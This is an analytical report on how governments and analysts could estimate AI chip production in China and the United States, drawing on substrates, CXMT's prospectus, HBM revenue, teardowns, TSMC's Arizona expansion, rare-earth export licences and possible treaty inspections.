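A count of substrates would be easier to convert into a count of chips than a count of chipmaking machines would be, because each package needs one substrate, the small board under the silicon that connects the package to the rest of the computer. If foreign companies supplied all of Huawei's substrates, their order books would put as tight an upper limit on estimates of its output as Samsung's once did, and would cover the 950PR too.

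The materials inside a substrate can also come from abroad. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone processor and found that its substrate contained Ajinomoto Build-up Film, an insulating material developed by the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Sales of the film would give a much looser limit than sales of finished substrates, because many other processors need it and large packages use more of it than small ones.

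Chinese firms are working on replacements. WG Tech has shown glass substrates that it says it can mass-produce and has begun delivering samples or small batches, but leonliao thinks the technology is at an early stage.

As long as Huawei relies on scarce foreign plants, tools or substrates, someone outside China has a figure that rises with its output. When all three are Chinese, the chip packages are just as easy to count, but only for people in China with access to the plants' test results, the toolmakers' service logs or the substrate makers' invoices. A foreign government would need a spy, a leak or an inspection agreement to see any of these records.

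Teardowns would still show who made a chip, but it would be harder to find out how many more exist. Ahmad and Wagner could tell that CXMT had made the memory in one version of the phone processor and that the memory had been packaged in week 45 of 2025. They could also identify SMIC's process from the size of its transistors. When TechInsights found a TSMC die, investigators could ask TSMC how many more there were, but SMIC has no reason to answer that question.

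### More sites, less certainty about each

As the number of factories grows, outsiders are more likely to find at least one but less likely to find them all. Suppose China has five fabs making AI dies, and analysts have an independent 70% chance of identifying each one. They would have a 99.8% chance of finding at least one, but only a 17% chance of finding all five. A single discovery would prove a violation if a country had promised to make no AI chips. Discovering some of the fabs would be much less helpful for checking a declared total, because missing even one could make the count wrong.

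Analysts' errors would probably be correlated across fabs, because they would apply similar yield guesses to every fab and a government order to favour AI chips would reach all of them at once. Extra sites would therefore improve the accuracy of the total less than if the errors were independent and partly cancelled. For five equal fabs, if each estimate were off by up to 50%, independently, the error in the total would be only about 22%. If every estimate were 50% too low, the total would also be 50% too low.

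Outsiders also have difficulty telling which plant made what. A die can start at SMIC, go to JCET or Tongfu for packaging and end up in a server that Huawei assembles somewhere else. Someone who added up each plant's apparent output could count the same chip twice, or leave it out because each plant seemed to be working for someone else. Shipments would be difficult to follow because wafers take up little space. The 138,000 wafers in the 2027 example would fit in about 5,500 standard boxes of 25, or about 15 a day.

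For a limit on national output, it doesn't matter much which company is credited with the chips. If Huawei's new fabs take over production of its Ascend chips, SMIC can give the freed wafers to Cambricon, and an analyst could badly misjudge both companies while getting China's total right. Inspectors would have a harder time because they visit particular buildings. To check one fab's declaration, they would need to know how many of its wafers left for packaging and where they went, so they would also need access to the packaging plants.

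## What outsiders could still see of a self-sufficient Chinese industry

Finished foreign accelerators used to be the easiest part of China's AI compute to count, because the sellers published their revenue and often needed export licences. If China makes all its own chips, outsiders will lose that count and depend more on what Chinese companies publish and on the few goods that still cross the border.

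### The accelerators China did not import

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that in 2026 China would acquire AI chips with the computing power of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal imports of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, would supply about 60% of that computing power, or about 730,000 chips on IFP's scale. Ascends made in China would supply another 25%, and the rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries.

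By May 2026 no H200s had arrived in China. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told Chinese companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware. Washington approved sales to ten large Chinese firms that month, but Forkast reports that the deals then stalled waiting for Chinese clearance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero. Bernstein had put it at 66% in 2024.

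China's total for the year could still be close to the forecast. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output converts to about 230,000 B300-equivalents, nearly three times the 80,000 that Grunewald expected. Adding the roughly 50,000 that the forecast included for smuggled and foreign-made chips brings the total to about 280,000 without any H200s.

Outsiders would know much less about that total computing power, however. Suppose Nvidia's records show the number of H200s to within 5%, and all other chips are known only to within 50%. If H200s provide 60% of the computing power, the worst-case error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. Without any H200s, it would be 50%.

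China still has the foreign chips it bought, including about 1.5 million H20s, but they are a shrinking share of its stock. Huawei's estimated 2026 output alone has nearly four times the computing power of all those H20s. If the H20s last three to six years, most will go out of use between 2027 and 2031.

Beijing could reverse this by letting H200s in. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of them would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Even one million would exceed Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

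### What CXMT disclosed to sell shares

CXMT, the memory maker that Huawei probably relies on for Chinese HBM, had to publish a prospectus before it listed in Shanghai in July 2026 and raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion). The table combines the draft prospectus, CXMT's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）* (2025), with details of the 2026 version from Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*, Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker CXMT posts blistering 466% leap in Shanghai IPO* (2026). DDR is ordinary memory for servers and PCs, and LPDDR is mainly for phones.

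| Subject | Disclosed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 94.6% of it was in use in the first half of 2025 | Number of wafers |
| Sales | DDR brought in 32% of 2025 revenue and LPDDR 66% | Any figure for HBM |
| Customers | The top five accounted for 60% of sales in the first half of 2025; partners include Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent | Names of several top customers, which appear as letters |
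| Supplies | Spending on silicon, photoresist, water and electricity | Names of the main suppliers |
| Investment | 29.5 billion yuan for three projects, none for HBM | A breakdown of the other 28 billion yuan or so |

The figures on supplies are more useful than they look. CXMT gives both its spending on each material and an index of the price it paid, so an outsider can work out how much more it bought:

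growth in quantity = growth in spending ÷ growth in price

Between 2022 and 2024, CXMT's spending on silicon wafers rose 31% while the price fell 34%, so it bought 1.97 times as many wafers. By the same calculation, it bought 1.76 times as much photoresist. Its electricity use rose to 2.34 times its 2022 level. Stockpiling and changes in the production process affect all three figures, but together the figures suggest that output roughly doubled.

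The number of wafers is harder to estimate than growth. CXMT spent 853 million yuan on silicon wafers in 2024. If each wafer cost 400 to 700 yuan, it bought between 102,000 and 178,000 a month, or 140,000 plus or minus 27%.

Revenue is a worse guide to output. CXMT's *长鑫科技集团股份有限公司2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its first half-year report as a listed company, gives revenue of 150.3 billion yuan, almost ten times that of a year earlier, but doesn't give output. Most of the increase came from higher memory prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that in the first quarter of 2026 CXMT shipped 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose about 57%.

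### The missing HBM

Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. The glossary of the December draft defines GDDR, a memory for graphics cards, but not HBM.

CXMT's sales figures still give a rough upper limit on its HBM output. DDR and LPDDR made up 98% of its 2025 revenue, so HBM can have brought in at most about 2%, or $170 million, unless CXMT counted it under one of those headings. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI used for smuggled memory, that would buy about 480,000 stacks of 24 GB. This limit is about 12 times the 40,000 stacks SemiAnalysis had projected CXMT would make that year, so it is too high to be of much use.

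It has since become looser, because the boom in ordinary memory has made HBM a smaller share of CXMT's revenue. In the first half of 2026, one percent of that revenue equaled sales of about 600,000 HBM stacks at the same price, so rounding in the published percentages could hide that many.

The Korea Herald's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory* offers two explanations for the lack of HBM spending. CXMT may not be ready to make HBM profitably, or it may be betting on the ordinary memory that its Korean rivals have neglected. CXMT could still have an HBM programme in either case. Wang and colleagues estimate that it was already using a small part of its capacity for HBM at the end of 2025, and the 28 billion yuan that CXMT has described only as working capital could pay for much more.

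Investors have reasons to ask for more information. Caixin Global (2026) reports that CXMT's high valuation depends partly on progress in HBM, and Counterpoint Research plans to track the yield of CXMT's 12-layer stacks. The stock exchange can ask questions too, and CXMT had to answer some about who controls it, its products, its customers and its costs in its *关于长鑫科技集团股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市预先审阅申请文件的问询函的回复* (2025).

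Outside investors have little power over CXMT. Only 6.73% of its shares were tradable at the listing, and state funds hold well over 30%. The listing has so far led more analysts to study CXMT's HBM, but it has produced few official figures for them to use.

### Other companies' accounts

SMIC has been publicly listed for years, but the figures for its most advanced capacity still come from outsiders such as Patel and colleagues. No one outside the company can look up how many of its wafers become Huawei's Ascend chips. Cambricon publishes the number of units it makes, which is much more helpful, but it is a far smaller supplier than Huawei.

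YMTC, China's largest maker of flash storage, may be next to list. It completed the coaching required for a share sale in August, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). A prospectus could help outsiders track its spending on bonding tools, which chipmakers also need for some kinds of stacked memory. But YMTC mainly makes storage, so outsiders can learn little about AI chips from its sales.

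Suppliers' accounts can fill some gaps. Xinfeng, a packaging company next to CXMT's factory in Hefei, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT, so its sales should rise and fall with the amount of CXMT memory it packages. Toolmakers' sales can indicate how fast the whole industry is adding capacity. Liao's *CXMT IPO* reports that etching and deposition tools take about half of CXMT's spending on production lines. An analyst could therefore add imports of these tools to the sales of listed firms such as Naura and AMEC, then roughly double the sum to estimate total spending on new lines. The estimate would not show which chips the lines were for.

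Many of these companies also want foreign money. By May 2026, 17 chip companies listed in mainland China had announced plans to list in Hong Kong too, and four had done so, according to Global Times. If Beijing stopped them from publishing accounts, they would find it harder to raise that money. But Beijing doesn't need to stop them, because CXMT raised a record sum with a prospectus that left out HBM, and other companies can probably leave out their most sensitive products too.

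### Huawei's roadmap and revenue

Huawei does not sell shares to the public, but it publishes a chip roadmap because it has to persuade customers to plan around its chips. Outsiders use the roadmap to convert estimates of Huawei's memory supply into estimates of computing power.

This conversion will matter more as Chinese HBM output grows. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. The roadmap is the main public evidence for Huawei's computing power per gigabyte. Huawei could stop publishing it and inform its largest customers privately, without reducing chip production.

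Reports of Huawei's revenue offer a check on the number of chips. The company expects about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, based on orders from firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Assuming an average price of $6,000 to $10,000 per chip, that is 1.2 to 2 million chips, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million. But the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20% because of demand, and some of the revenue may come from whole systems. The check also depends on sources continuing to tell journalists what Huawei expects to earn.

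### Chips that reach foreign laboratories

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry put TechInsights, the Canadian teardown firm, on its "unreliable entity" list. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) notes that the firm had just published its analysis of the Ascend 910C. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reports that the listing bars TechInsights from doing business with anyone in China. Particle.news' *China Blacklists TechInsights After Huawei Chip Teardowns* adds that people and organisations in China may not give the firm information, and that the ban extends to its Japanese, Korean and European branches.

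The teardown may not have been the only reason for the listing. The same notice also listed makers of anti-drone equipment, according to Geopolitechs, and China tightened its export controls on rare earths at the same time. Whatever the motive, the listing showed other laboratories that they could lose their Chinese business if they studied Huawei's chips.

The ban has not stopped the work. TechInsights published new analyses of SMIC's manufacturing process in March and May 2026. The Huawei phone processor that Ahmad and Wagner took apart contained memory packaged in early November 2025, about a month after the ban. A laboratory outside China can buy a phone from a reseller without Huawei's help.

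AI accelerators are harder to get, because Huawei sells them mainly to large Chinese companies. CXMT also sells its memory mostly at home, and earned only 3% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and Hong Kong. PC makers such as Dell and HP now reportedly buy from it, so more of its ordinary memory should reach foreign laboratories. That will help them judge CXMT's manufacturing process, but they will still need to get an accelerator to examine its HBM.

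With enough chips, a laboratory might estimate how many exist. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. The standard formula is:

estimated total = highest serial number × (1 + 1 ÷ number of samples) − 1

If the highest serial number among 20 Ascend chips were 950,000, the estimate of the total made would be about 1 million, with a typical error of 5%. This works only if Huawei numbers its chips in order and the 20 are a random sample. Huawei could easily prevent this by scrambling the numbers.

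### Materials China still has to buy

Photoresist is the hardest of these sources of information for Beijing to close today. Chinese firms still supply almost none of the photoresist used in DUV lithography, so cutting off foreign sellers would stop the factories.

CXMT's accounts make the sellers' records more useful. By Liao's figures, CXMT spent about 1.4 billion yuan on photoresist in 2025. If the Japanese government added up its companies' sales to China and subtracted CXMT's share, it could better estimate how much went to SMIC and other buyers. It would still have to allow for stockpiles and suppliers in other countries.

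Foreign sellers of machine parts have weaker records because they don't always know who the final customer is. When intermediaries bought components for China's EUV prototype, the sellers didn't necessarily know that the parts were for a lithography machine in Shenzhen.

Satellite images and measurements of power use can reveal large factories and data centres wherever their parts come from.

### Companies that are hard to trace

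Huawei's suppliers are especially hard to track. *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts about 160 organisations on the American trade blacklist that its author considers related to Huawei. Some of the most important connections are indirect. Yuliangsheng, which developed the immersion DUV machine that SMIC tested, belongs to SiCarrier, a company spun out of Huawei. The AI Futures Project could not establish how either firm relates to the state's EUV programme.

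Even basic facts can be hard to check from abroad. A Chinese website says Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022, but the page it cites does not open outside China. In December 2023 a shareholder in SMEE, the older lithography company, announced online that SMEE had built a 28 nm machine. The post was promptly deleted, and outsiders could not tell whether the claim was false or was true but not meant to be public.

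CXMT's draft prospectus names most of its subsidiaries but conceals the identities of others, calling them "Company A", "Company B" and so on. The consolidated accounts still include the unnamed subsidiaries' revenue and costs, so leaving out the names hides what a particular subsidiary does more than it hides the size of the whole group.

American export controls are one reason for this secrecy. A company that Washington can't connect to Huawei has a better chance of buying foreign tools, and Patel and colleagues report that some of Huawei's new fabs are not under export controls. Self-sufficiency would weaken this motive, since a company that needs nothing from abroad has less to fear from an American blacklist. It might be more willing to advertise what it makes. But Beijing would still have military and diplomatic reasons to keep the country's AI chip output secret, and would no longer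 need foreign suppliers who might reveal it.

### Whether growth makes up for the lost imports

Growth has made Chinese memory companies much more open about their finances, but it has not brought the same openness about AI chips. The lost import records were more useful for counting AI chips than anything that has replaced them.

An outsider's estimate of the HBM stacks available in China in 2027 could be off by 61% if the memory is Chinese-made, compared with an assumed 10% if it is imported. Even if CXMT published its exact number of HBM wafers, which its accounts do not currently include, the error would fall only to 43%, because the yield could still be anywhere between 20% and 50%.

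HBM revenue would be more useful, because it comes only from stacks that worked well enough to sell. If outsiders knew the average price to within 20%, they could estimate the number sold about as precisely, which would recover most of the information they lost when the imports stopped. But Samsung and SK Hynix don't consistently report HBM revenue either, even though they have far more foreign shareholders to satisfy than CXMT does and no comparable orders to keep it secret. CXMT's first annual report as a listed company, due by the end of April 2027, will show whether investors have persuaded it to publish the figure.

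## What moving production to the United States changes for China

Taiwanese and South Korean companies make most parts of American AI chips. They will still publish accounts after they move work to the United States, but fewer parts will pass through customs on the way to an American data centre.

The effect on China depends on which production steps move. Chip fabrication is moving first, but its records are of little use for estimating AI chip output. Records of packaging and HBM production are much more useful, and American plants will probably do little of that work for the leading AI chips before 2028.

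### What China can see now

TSMC's monthly revenue is the earliest public sign of a change in output. TSMC publishes it about ten days after the month ends, as a single total that also covers phone and computer chips. Each quarter, TSMC also breaks down its revenue by manufacturing process, and Nvidia reports its sales and the value of its inventory.

Taiwan also publishes monthly figures on how much computer equipment, including AI servers, it ships to the United States, and South Korea releases its first semiconductor export totals for each month before the month is over. Neither country counts AI chips separately, and a jump in Korean exports could just reflect higher memory prices.

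The Chinese government has better access than any foreign analyst to the Chinese companies that supply American data centres. Foxconn Industrial Internet, a Shanghai-listed subsidiary of Hon Hai, assembles AI servers. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, both listed in Shenzhen, make optical transceivers, which carry data between servers over glass fibre. Anyone can read these companies' accounts, but the government could also ask to see their orders. If a data centre needs 2.5 transceivers for each AI chip, an order for 1 million transceivers implies about 400,000 chips. The ratio depends on the network's design, which the supplier may know. Moving chip production to Arizona would not affect this source of information unless American buyers also dropped their Chinese suppliers.

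Most of the documented espionage concerns technology rather than production volumes. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. Proofpoint, a security company, reported in July 2025 that hackers aligned with the Chinese state had targeted Taiwanese chip firms and the investment analysts who follow them. An analyst's files could well include unpublished estimates of orders. The public does not know whether Beijing has ever obtained a production total this way.

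### From accounts to chip counts

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's advanced wafers, packaging and HBM goes to the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The estimate relies on public figures, so an analyst in Beijing could repeat it.

Logic wafers are the easiest part to count, but counting them is the least useful. Dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by estimated wafer prices gives about 3.4 million wafers in 2025. The four designers used only about 10% of them, and Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. If the share were actually 9% or 11%, the estimate of AI wafers would be off by about a tenth, even with an exact total.

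Packaging is a better guide, because the four designers used about 87% of the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips. TSMC does not publish that capacity. Epoch AI takes year-end figures from the trade press (35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025) and assumes steady growth in between. That makes about 645,000 packaging wafers in 2025, give or take 7%. These wafers carry the dies and memory stacks through packaging, so the conversion is:

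chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging success

Epoch AI works out the number of packages per wafer from the area of the parts. Blackwell's two logic dies cover about 1,600 mm², and its eight memory stacks, each 11 mm square, cover another 968 mm². Allowing for gaps and for the wasted space at the edge of a round wafer, perhaps 16 packages fit. If 95% of them work, TSMC's capacity in 2025 was enough for:

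645,000 × 16 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8 million Blackwell-sized chips

This limit covers all designers together, and it would be higher for smaller chips. It is most useful when packaging is scarce. In the first quarter of 2025, the chips Epoch AI estimated mainly from sales would have needed 99% of the packaging capacity it estimated from the trade press, so the limit was almost the same as the best estimate. By the last quarter the figure fell to 84%, because TSMC added capacity faster than the designers used it.

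HBM became scarcer over the same period, and the four designers' share of it rose from about 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market by dividing one maker's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron reported nearly $2 billion for the quarter that ended in August 2025. If its share was 21%, the whole market was worth about $9.5 billion that quarter. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to $35 billion for 2025, which matches Micron's own figure for the market that year. The market shares come from outside analysts, so each quarterly estimate is less reliable than the annual total.

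Nvidia's accounts can also be used to estimate how many chips it has made but not sold, which sales figures leave out. In January 2026 it held finished goods that had cost $8.8 billion to make. Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory relates to data centre chips. About $2.4 billion of the finished goods was probably 700,000 H200s, made at a cost of $3,480 each, that Nvidia had hoped to sell to China. If a Blackwell costs about $6,500 to make, the rest of the data centre stock comes to between 570,000 and 710,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI checked this method on the H20s that Nvidia wrote off after Washington stopped their sale in 2025. The $1.9 billion write-off converts to between 600,000 and 700,000 chips, the same range that journalists had reported.

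The method works much less well for companies that design chips for their own use. To estimate Google's output in early 2026, Epoch AI started with Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in quarterly AI revenue, subtracted 40% for networking equipment, and assumed that 85% of the remainder came from Google. The result was 441,000 chips, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000, or about 41% either side of the midpoint. For Amazon, Epoch AI extended the previous year's growth of about 17% a quarter and allowed for a 30% error. China would have this problem wherever the chips were made, and the problem will get worse if Google and Amazon take more of the market from Nvidia.

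### How far production has moved

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made 4 nm chips in volume since the last quarter of 2024, and TSMC describes its yield as comparable to that of its factories in Taiwan. Nvidia uses this generation of manufacturing technology for its Blackwell chips, and the two companies unveiled the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025.

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that machines would go into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. TSMC aims to make 3 nm chips in volume at the second factory from the second half of 2027, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026). TSMC began building a fifth factory on 4 December 2026 but has not said when it will open.

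TSMC plans to make the site much larger. Its total American commitment is $265 billion, according to James (2026), *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. It plans to offer processes down to 2 nm and its successor, A14, and to package chips on the same site, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* says that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona once the announced factories are complete.

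TSMC is vaguer about wafer starts, promising only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month in its description of the Arizona site. Its first plan, in 2020, was for 20,000 a month.

 

Even 20,000 wafers a month, the low end of what TSMC describes, would be a lot for AI. The four designers used about 345,000 advanced wafers in 2025, and a factory with that output could supply 70% of them if it made nothing else. In practice, it also makes a lot of other chips. Apple is the site's first and largest customer, and AMD is a lead partner in the first factory.

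Packaging is further behind. TSMC broke ground on an Arizona packaging plant in April 2026, and an executive told Reuters that it aimed to offer CoWoS there before 2029, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* describes three more plants on a site where two already run.

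The table adds the other main projects. Dates for companies other than TSMC come from their announcements between 2024 and early 2026, and some may have slipped since.

| Step | American plant | Start of production |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm in late 2024; 3 nm planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Logic dies | Intel, Arizona | 2025 for its newest process, 18A |
| Logic dies | Samsung, Texas | Planned for 2026 |
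| Memory wafers | Micron, Idaho | Planned for mid-2027 |
| HBM stacking and packaging | SK Hynix, Indiana | Planned for the second half of 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | Intel, New Mexico | 2024 |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor, Arizona | Planned for early 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Arizona | CoWoS planned before 2029 |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai and Wistron, Texas | Planned for 2026 |

Some of these plants will still depend on imports. SK Hynix plans to stack and package HBM in Indiana, but it makes the memory dies in South Korea, so it will ship them across the Pacific. Micron, the smallest of the three HBM makers, is the only one that plans to make large numbers of memory wafers in the United States.

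### One die, two routes

Suppose TSMC makes a Blackwell die in Arizona. Without CoWoS packaging there, TSMC has to send the die to Taiwan and join it to Korean HBM. The finished chip then enters the United States as an import, either on its own for a server assembler there or inside a server assembled in Taiwan or Mexico.

Once Amkor or TSMC can package chips in Arizona, the die can stay in the United States throughout production. Trucks can take it to the packaging plant and then take the finished chip to Texas, where Hon Hai or Wistron puts it in a server.

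| Public record | Packaging in Taiwan | Packaging in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| American and Taiwanese trade figures for the die | Yes | Disappears |
| Korean exports of HBM | Yes, to Taiwan | Survives as exports to the United States; disappears if Micron makes the memory in Idaho |
| American import figures for the finished chip or server | Yes | Disappears |
| TSMC's revenue | Yes | Survives, but leaves out packaging by Amkor |
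| Amkor's revenue | No | New, if Amkor does the packaging |
| Nvidia's revenue and inventory | Yes | Survives |
| Permits and subsidy announcements | For the chip factory | Survives, with more for the packaging plant |

TSMC's accounts include Arizona, so Chinese analysts can still estimate its wafer output from revenue, but they would have to adjust the price. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. If a fifth of TSMC's advanced wafers came from Arizona and cost 20% more, the average price would rise by 4%, and an analyst who used the old price would overestimate output by 4%. TSMC also reports the profit of its Arizona subsidiary separately, which gives a rough idea of how busy the site is.

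Permits and subsidy announcements help show when new capacity will start production. TSMC had to get an air permit before it could start building its third Arizona factory, and a spokesperson confirmed the approval in Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025). Subsidy announcements give production dates, but these become outdated. NIST, the American standards agency that handled the subsidies, expected volume production at the first factory by the first half of 2025 and at the second in 2028. The first started early, and TSMC now expects the second to start early too. Neither kind of record shows how many of a factory's wafers are for AI.

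The trade figures that disappear combine AI servers with other computers, so they are a poor way to count chips. They are more useful for working out where the chips go. Suppose American companies make 10 million AI chips a year abroad and 6 million enter the United States. If Chinese analysts can estimate those imports to within 10%, their error is at most 600,000 chips.

If American plants made all 10 million, the analysts would have to estimate total production and subtract exports. A 10% error in each figure would be 1 million chips for production and 400,000 for exports. In the worst case the errors would add up to 1.4 million, or 23% of the 6 million chips that stayed in the United States. Onshoring could therefore make the American stock much harder for China to estimate, even if China's estimate of American production stayed almost unchanged. Cloud companies' accounts and satellite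 images of data centres would partly replace the import figures.

### A secret production line

Some American chip production is meant to be hard to see. In September 2024 the American government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for government use, mainly by the military. A year later it put that money towards a stake of about 10% in Intel. The programme's budget is public, but its products and quantities are not.

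The award is about 1% of what TSMC has committed to Arizona. That is probably too little to pay for AI chip production on Nvidia's scale, but even a small line can make many chips. About 60 dies of Blackwell's size fit on a wafer, and if 70% of them work, each wafer yields 21 two-die chips. A line that started 500 wafers a month could make 126,000 such chips a year, before packaging losses. That is about 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and well within the margin of error of any Chinese estimate.

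A secret programme to make 1 million chips a year would be much harder to hide. Intel could plausibly supply the roughly 4,000 wafers a month it would need, and has its own packaging plant in New Mexico. But at eight stacks per chip, the programme would need 8 million HBM stacks, about a sixth of what Nvidia's 2026 chips require. The stacks would have to come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, and a sale of that size would be difficult to conceal in their accounts. At $6,500 each, the chips would cost $6.5 billion a year to make, more than twice the whole Secure Enclave award. The data centres to run them would use more than a gigawatt of electricity.

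An easier way for Washington to build a secret stock is to buy ordinary Nvidia chips and install them at classified sites. The purchases would still appear in Nvidia's revenue, so China's estimate of production would be correct, but China would not know where the chips were or who was using them.

A hidden line of 126,000 chips would matter much more under a strict agreement. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Under that limit, China would want to know about military production lines, even those too small to affect its estimate of the American total.

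### What rare-earth licences tell Beijing

American chip factories still depend on some Chinese materials, and Beijing can ask how the factories will use them. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence to ship seven rare earths out of China, including yttrium, which TechNews' *中國稀土禁令發威！氧化釔驚現 150 倍價差，西方半導體與軍工臨斷鏈危機* (2026) calls indispensable to chipmaking. China has about 90% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity, according to Zhou (2026), a lawyer's briefing for European companies. The Chinese supplier applies for the licence, but the foreign customer has to provide detailed, verifiable information on who will use the material and for what.

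Some companies have had to provide much more. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that China's commerce ministry was asking for production details and confidential client lists, according to the Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*. LatestLY's article of the same title reports that one company had sent a video of its production line, along with customers' names and some of their orders.

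These rules are still in force. In October 2026 the ministry said it was ready to keep reviewing licences for Europe (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). It had added new reporting rules and penalties for evasion in June (Gao, *China tightens export controls on strategic minerals with new whistleblower system*, 2026).

Beijing could use the licences to gauge activity at American chip factories, much as outsiders use photoresist sales to gauge activity at Chinese ones. Chipmakers use yttrium compounds to protect the inside of etching machines from plasma, and they have to replace the coated parts as they wear out. If a supplier named an Arizona factory as the end user and orders for that factory doubled, Beijing could infer that it had more machines or was running them harder. This would be useful because TSMC doesn't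 publish wafer starts for the site. But Beijing couldn't tell from the orders which chips the machines were making, and many parts reach the factory through several companies, some of which may hold stocks or buy yttrium elsewhere.

Under a later rule, China would ask for information more directly. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* covers magnets, components that contain them, and sputtering targets, the slabs of material that machines use to coat wafers with thin films. A company outside China would need Beijing's permission to export any of these if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value, or $10,000 of a $10 million component.

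Beijing would decide case by case whether to grant permits for goods used to make logic chips at 14 nm or below, a category that includes all leading AI chips. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* notes that the technical limits are almost identical to those in American export controls on China. Each seller would also have to tell the next buyer what percentage of the item's value came from Chinese rare earths, so the buyer would know whether it needed a permit too.

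The provisions on foreign-made goods have never taken effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China paused the new controls that November after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. It has now extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists Notice 61 among the suspended measures.

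| Chinese rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement 18 (2025) | Exports of seven rare earths from China | In force |
| Notice 61 (2025) | Foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Announcement 46 (2024), first clause | Dual-use goods for American military users | Banned |
| Announcement 46 (2024), second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |

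*China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (Wang, 2026) gives the details of the last suspension. The ban on sales to military users remains in place (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Chinese suppliers therefore can't legally sell dual-use materials for a programme like Secure Enclave, and Beijing won't receive an honest licence application that describes the programme.

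Onshoring would also limit what Notice 61 could reveal if China brought it back. A Japanese company that made sputtering targets in Japan would need a Chinese licence to send them to Arizona. If it made them in Arizona instead, the sale would not be an export and would not need one. Beijing would still get information from the licence for the raw metal, but that information would be one step further removed from the chip factory.

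### Plants that Washington could open

Onshoring would also let the United States promise Chinese inspectors access to the factories that make its AI chips. Washington can't promise that now because most of the chips are made in Taiwan. Taipei would have to agree, and Beijing does not recognise Taiwan's government. Washington could pass the laws needed for inspections of a plant in Arizona, even one that TSMC owns, without another government's agreement.

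The United States has let a rival's inspectors into private industry before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a company's rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and monitored what left it. A company running an AI chip factory would probably object more strongly, because it makes chips for many customers and has manufacturing secrets that Chinese competitors want. Inspectors who counted sealed packages at the exit would learn less about these secrets than inspectors on the factory floor.

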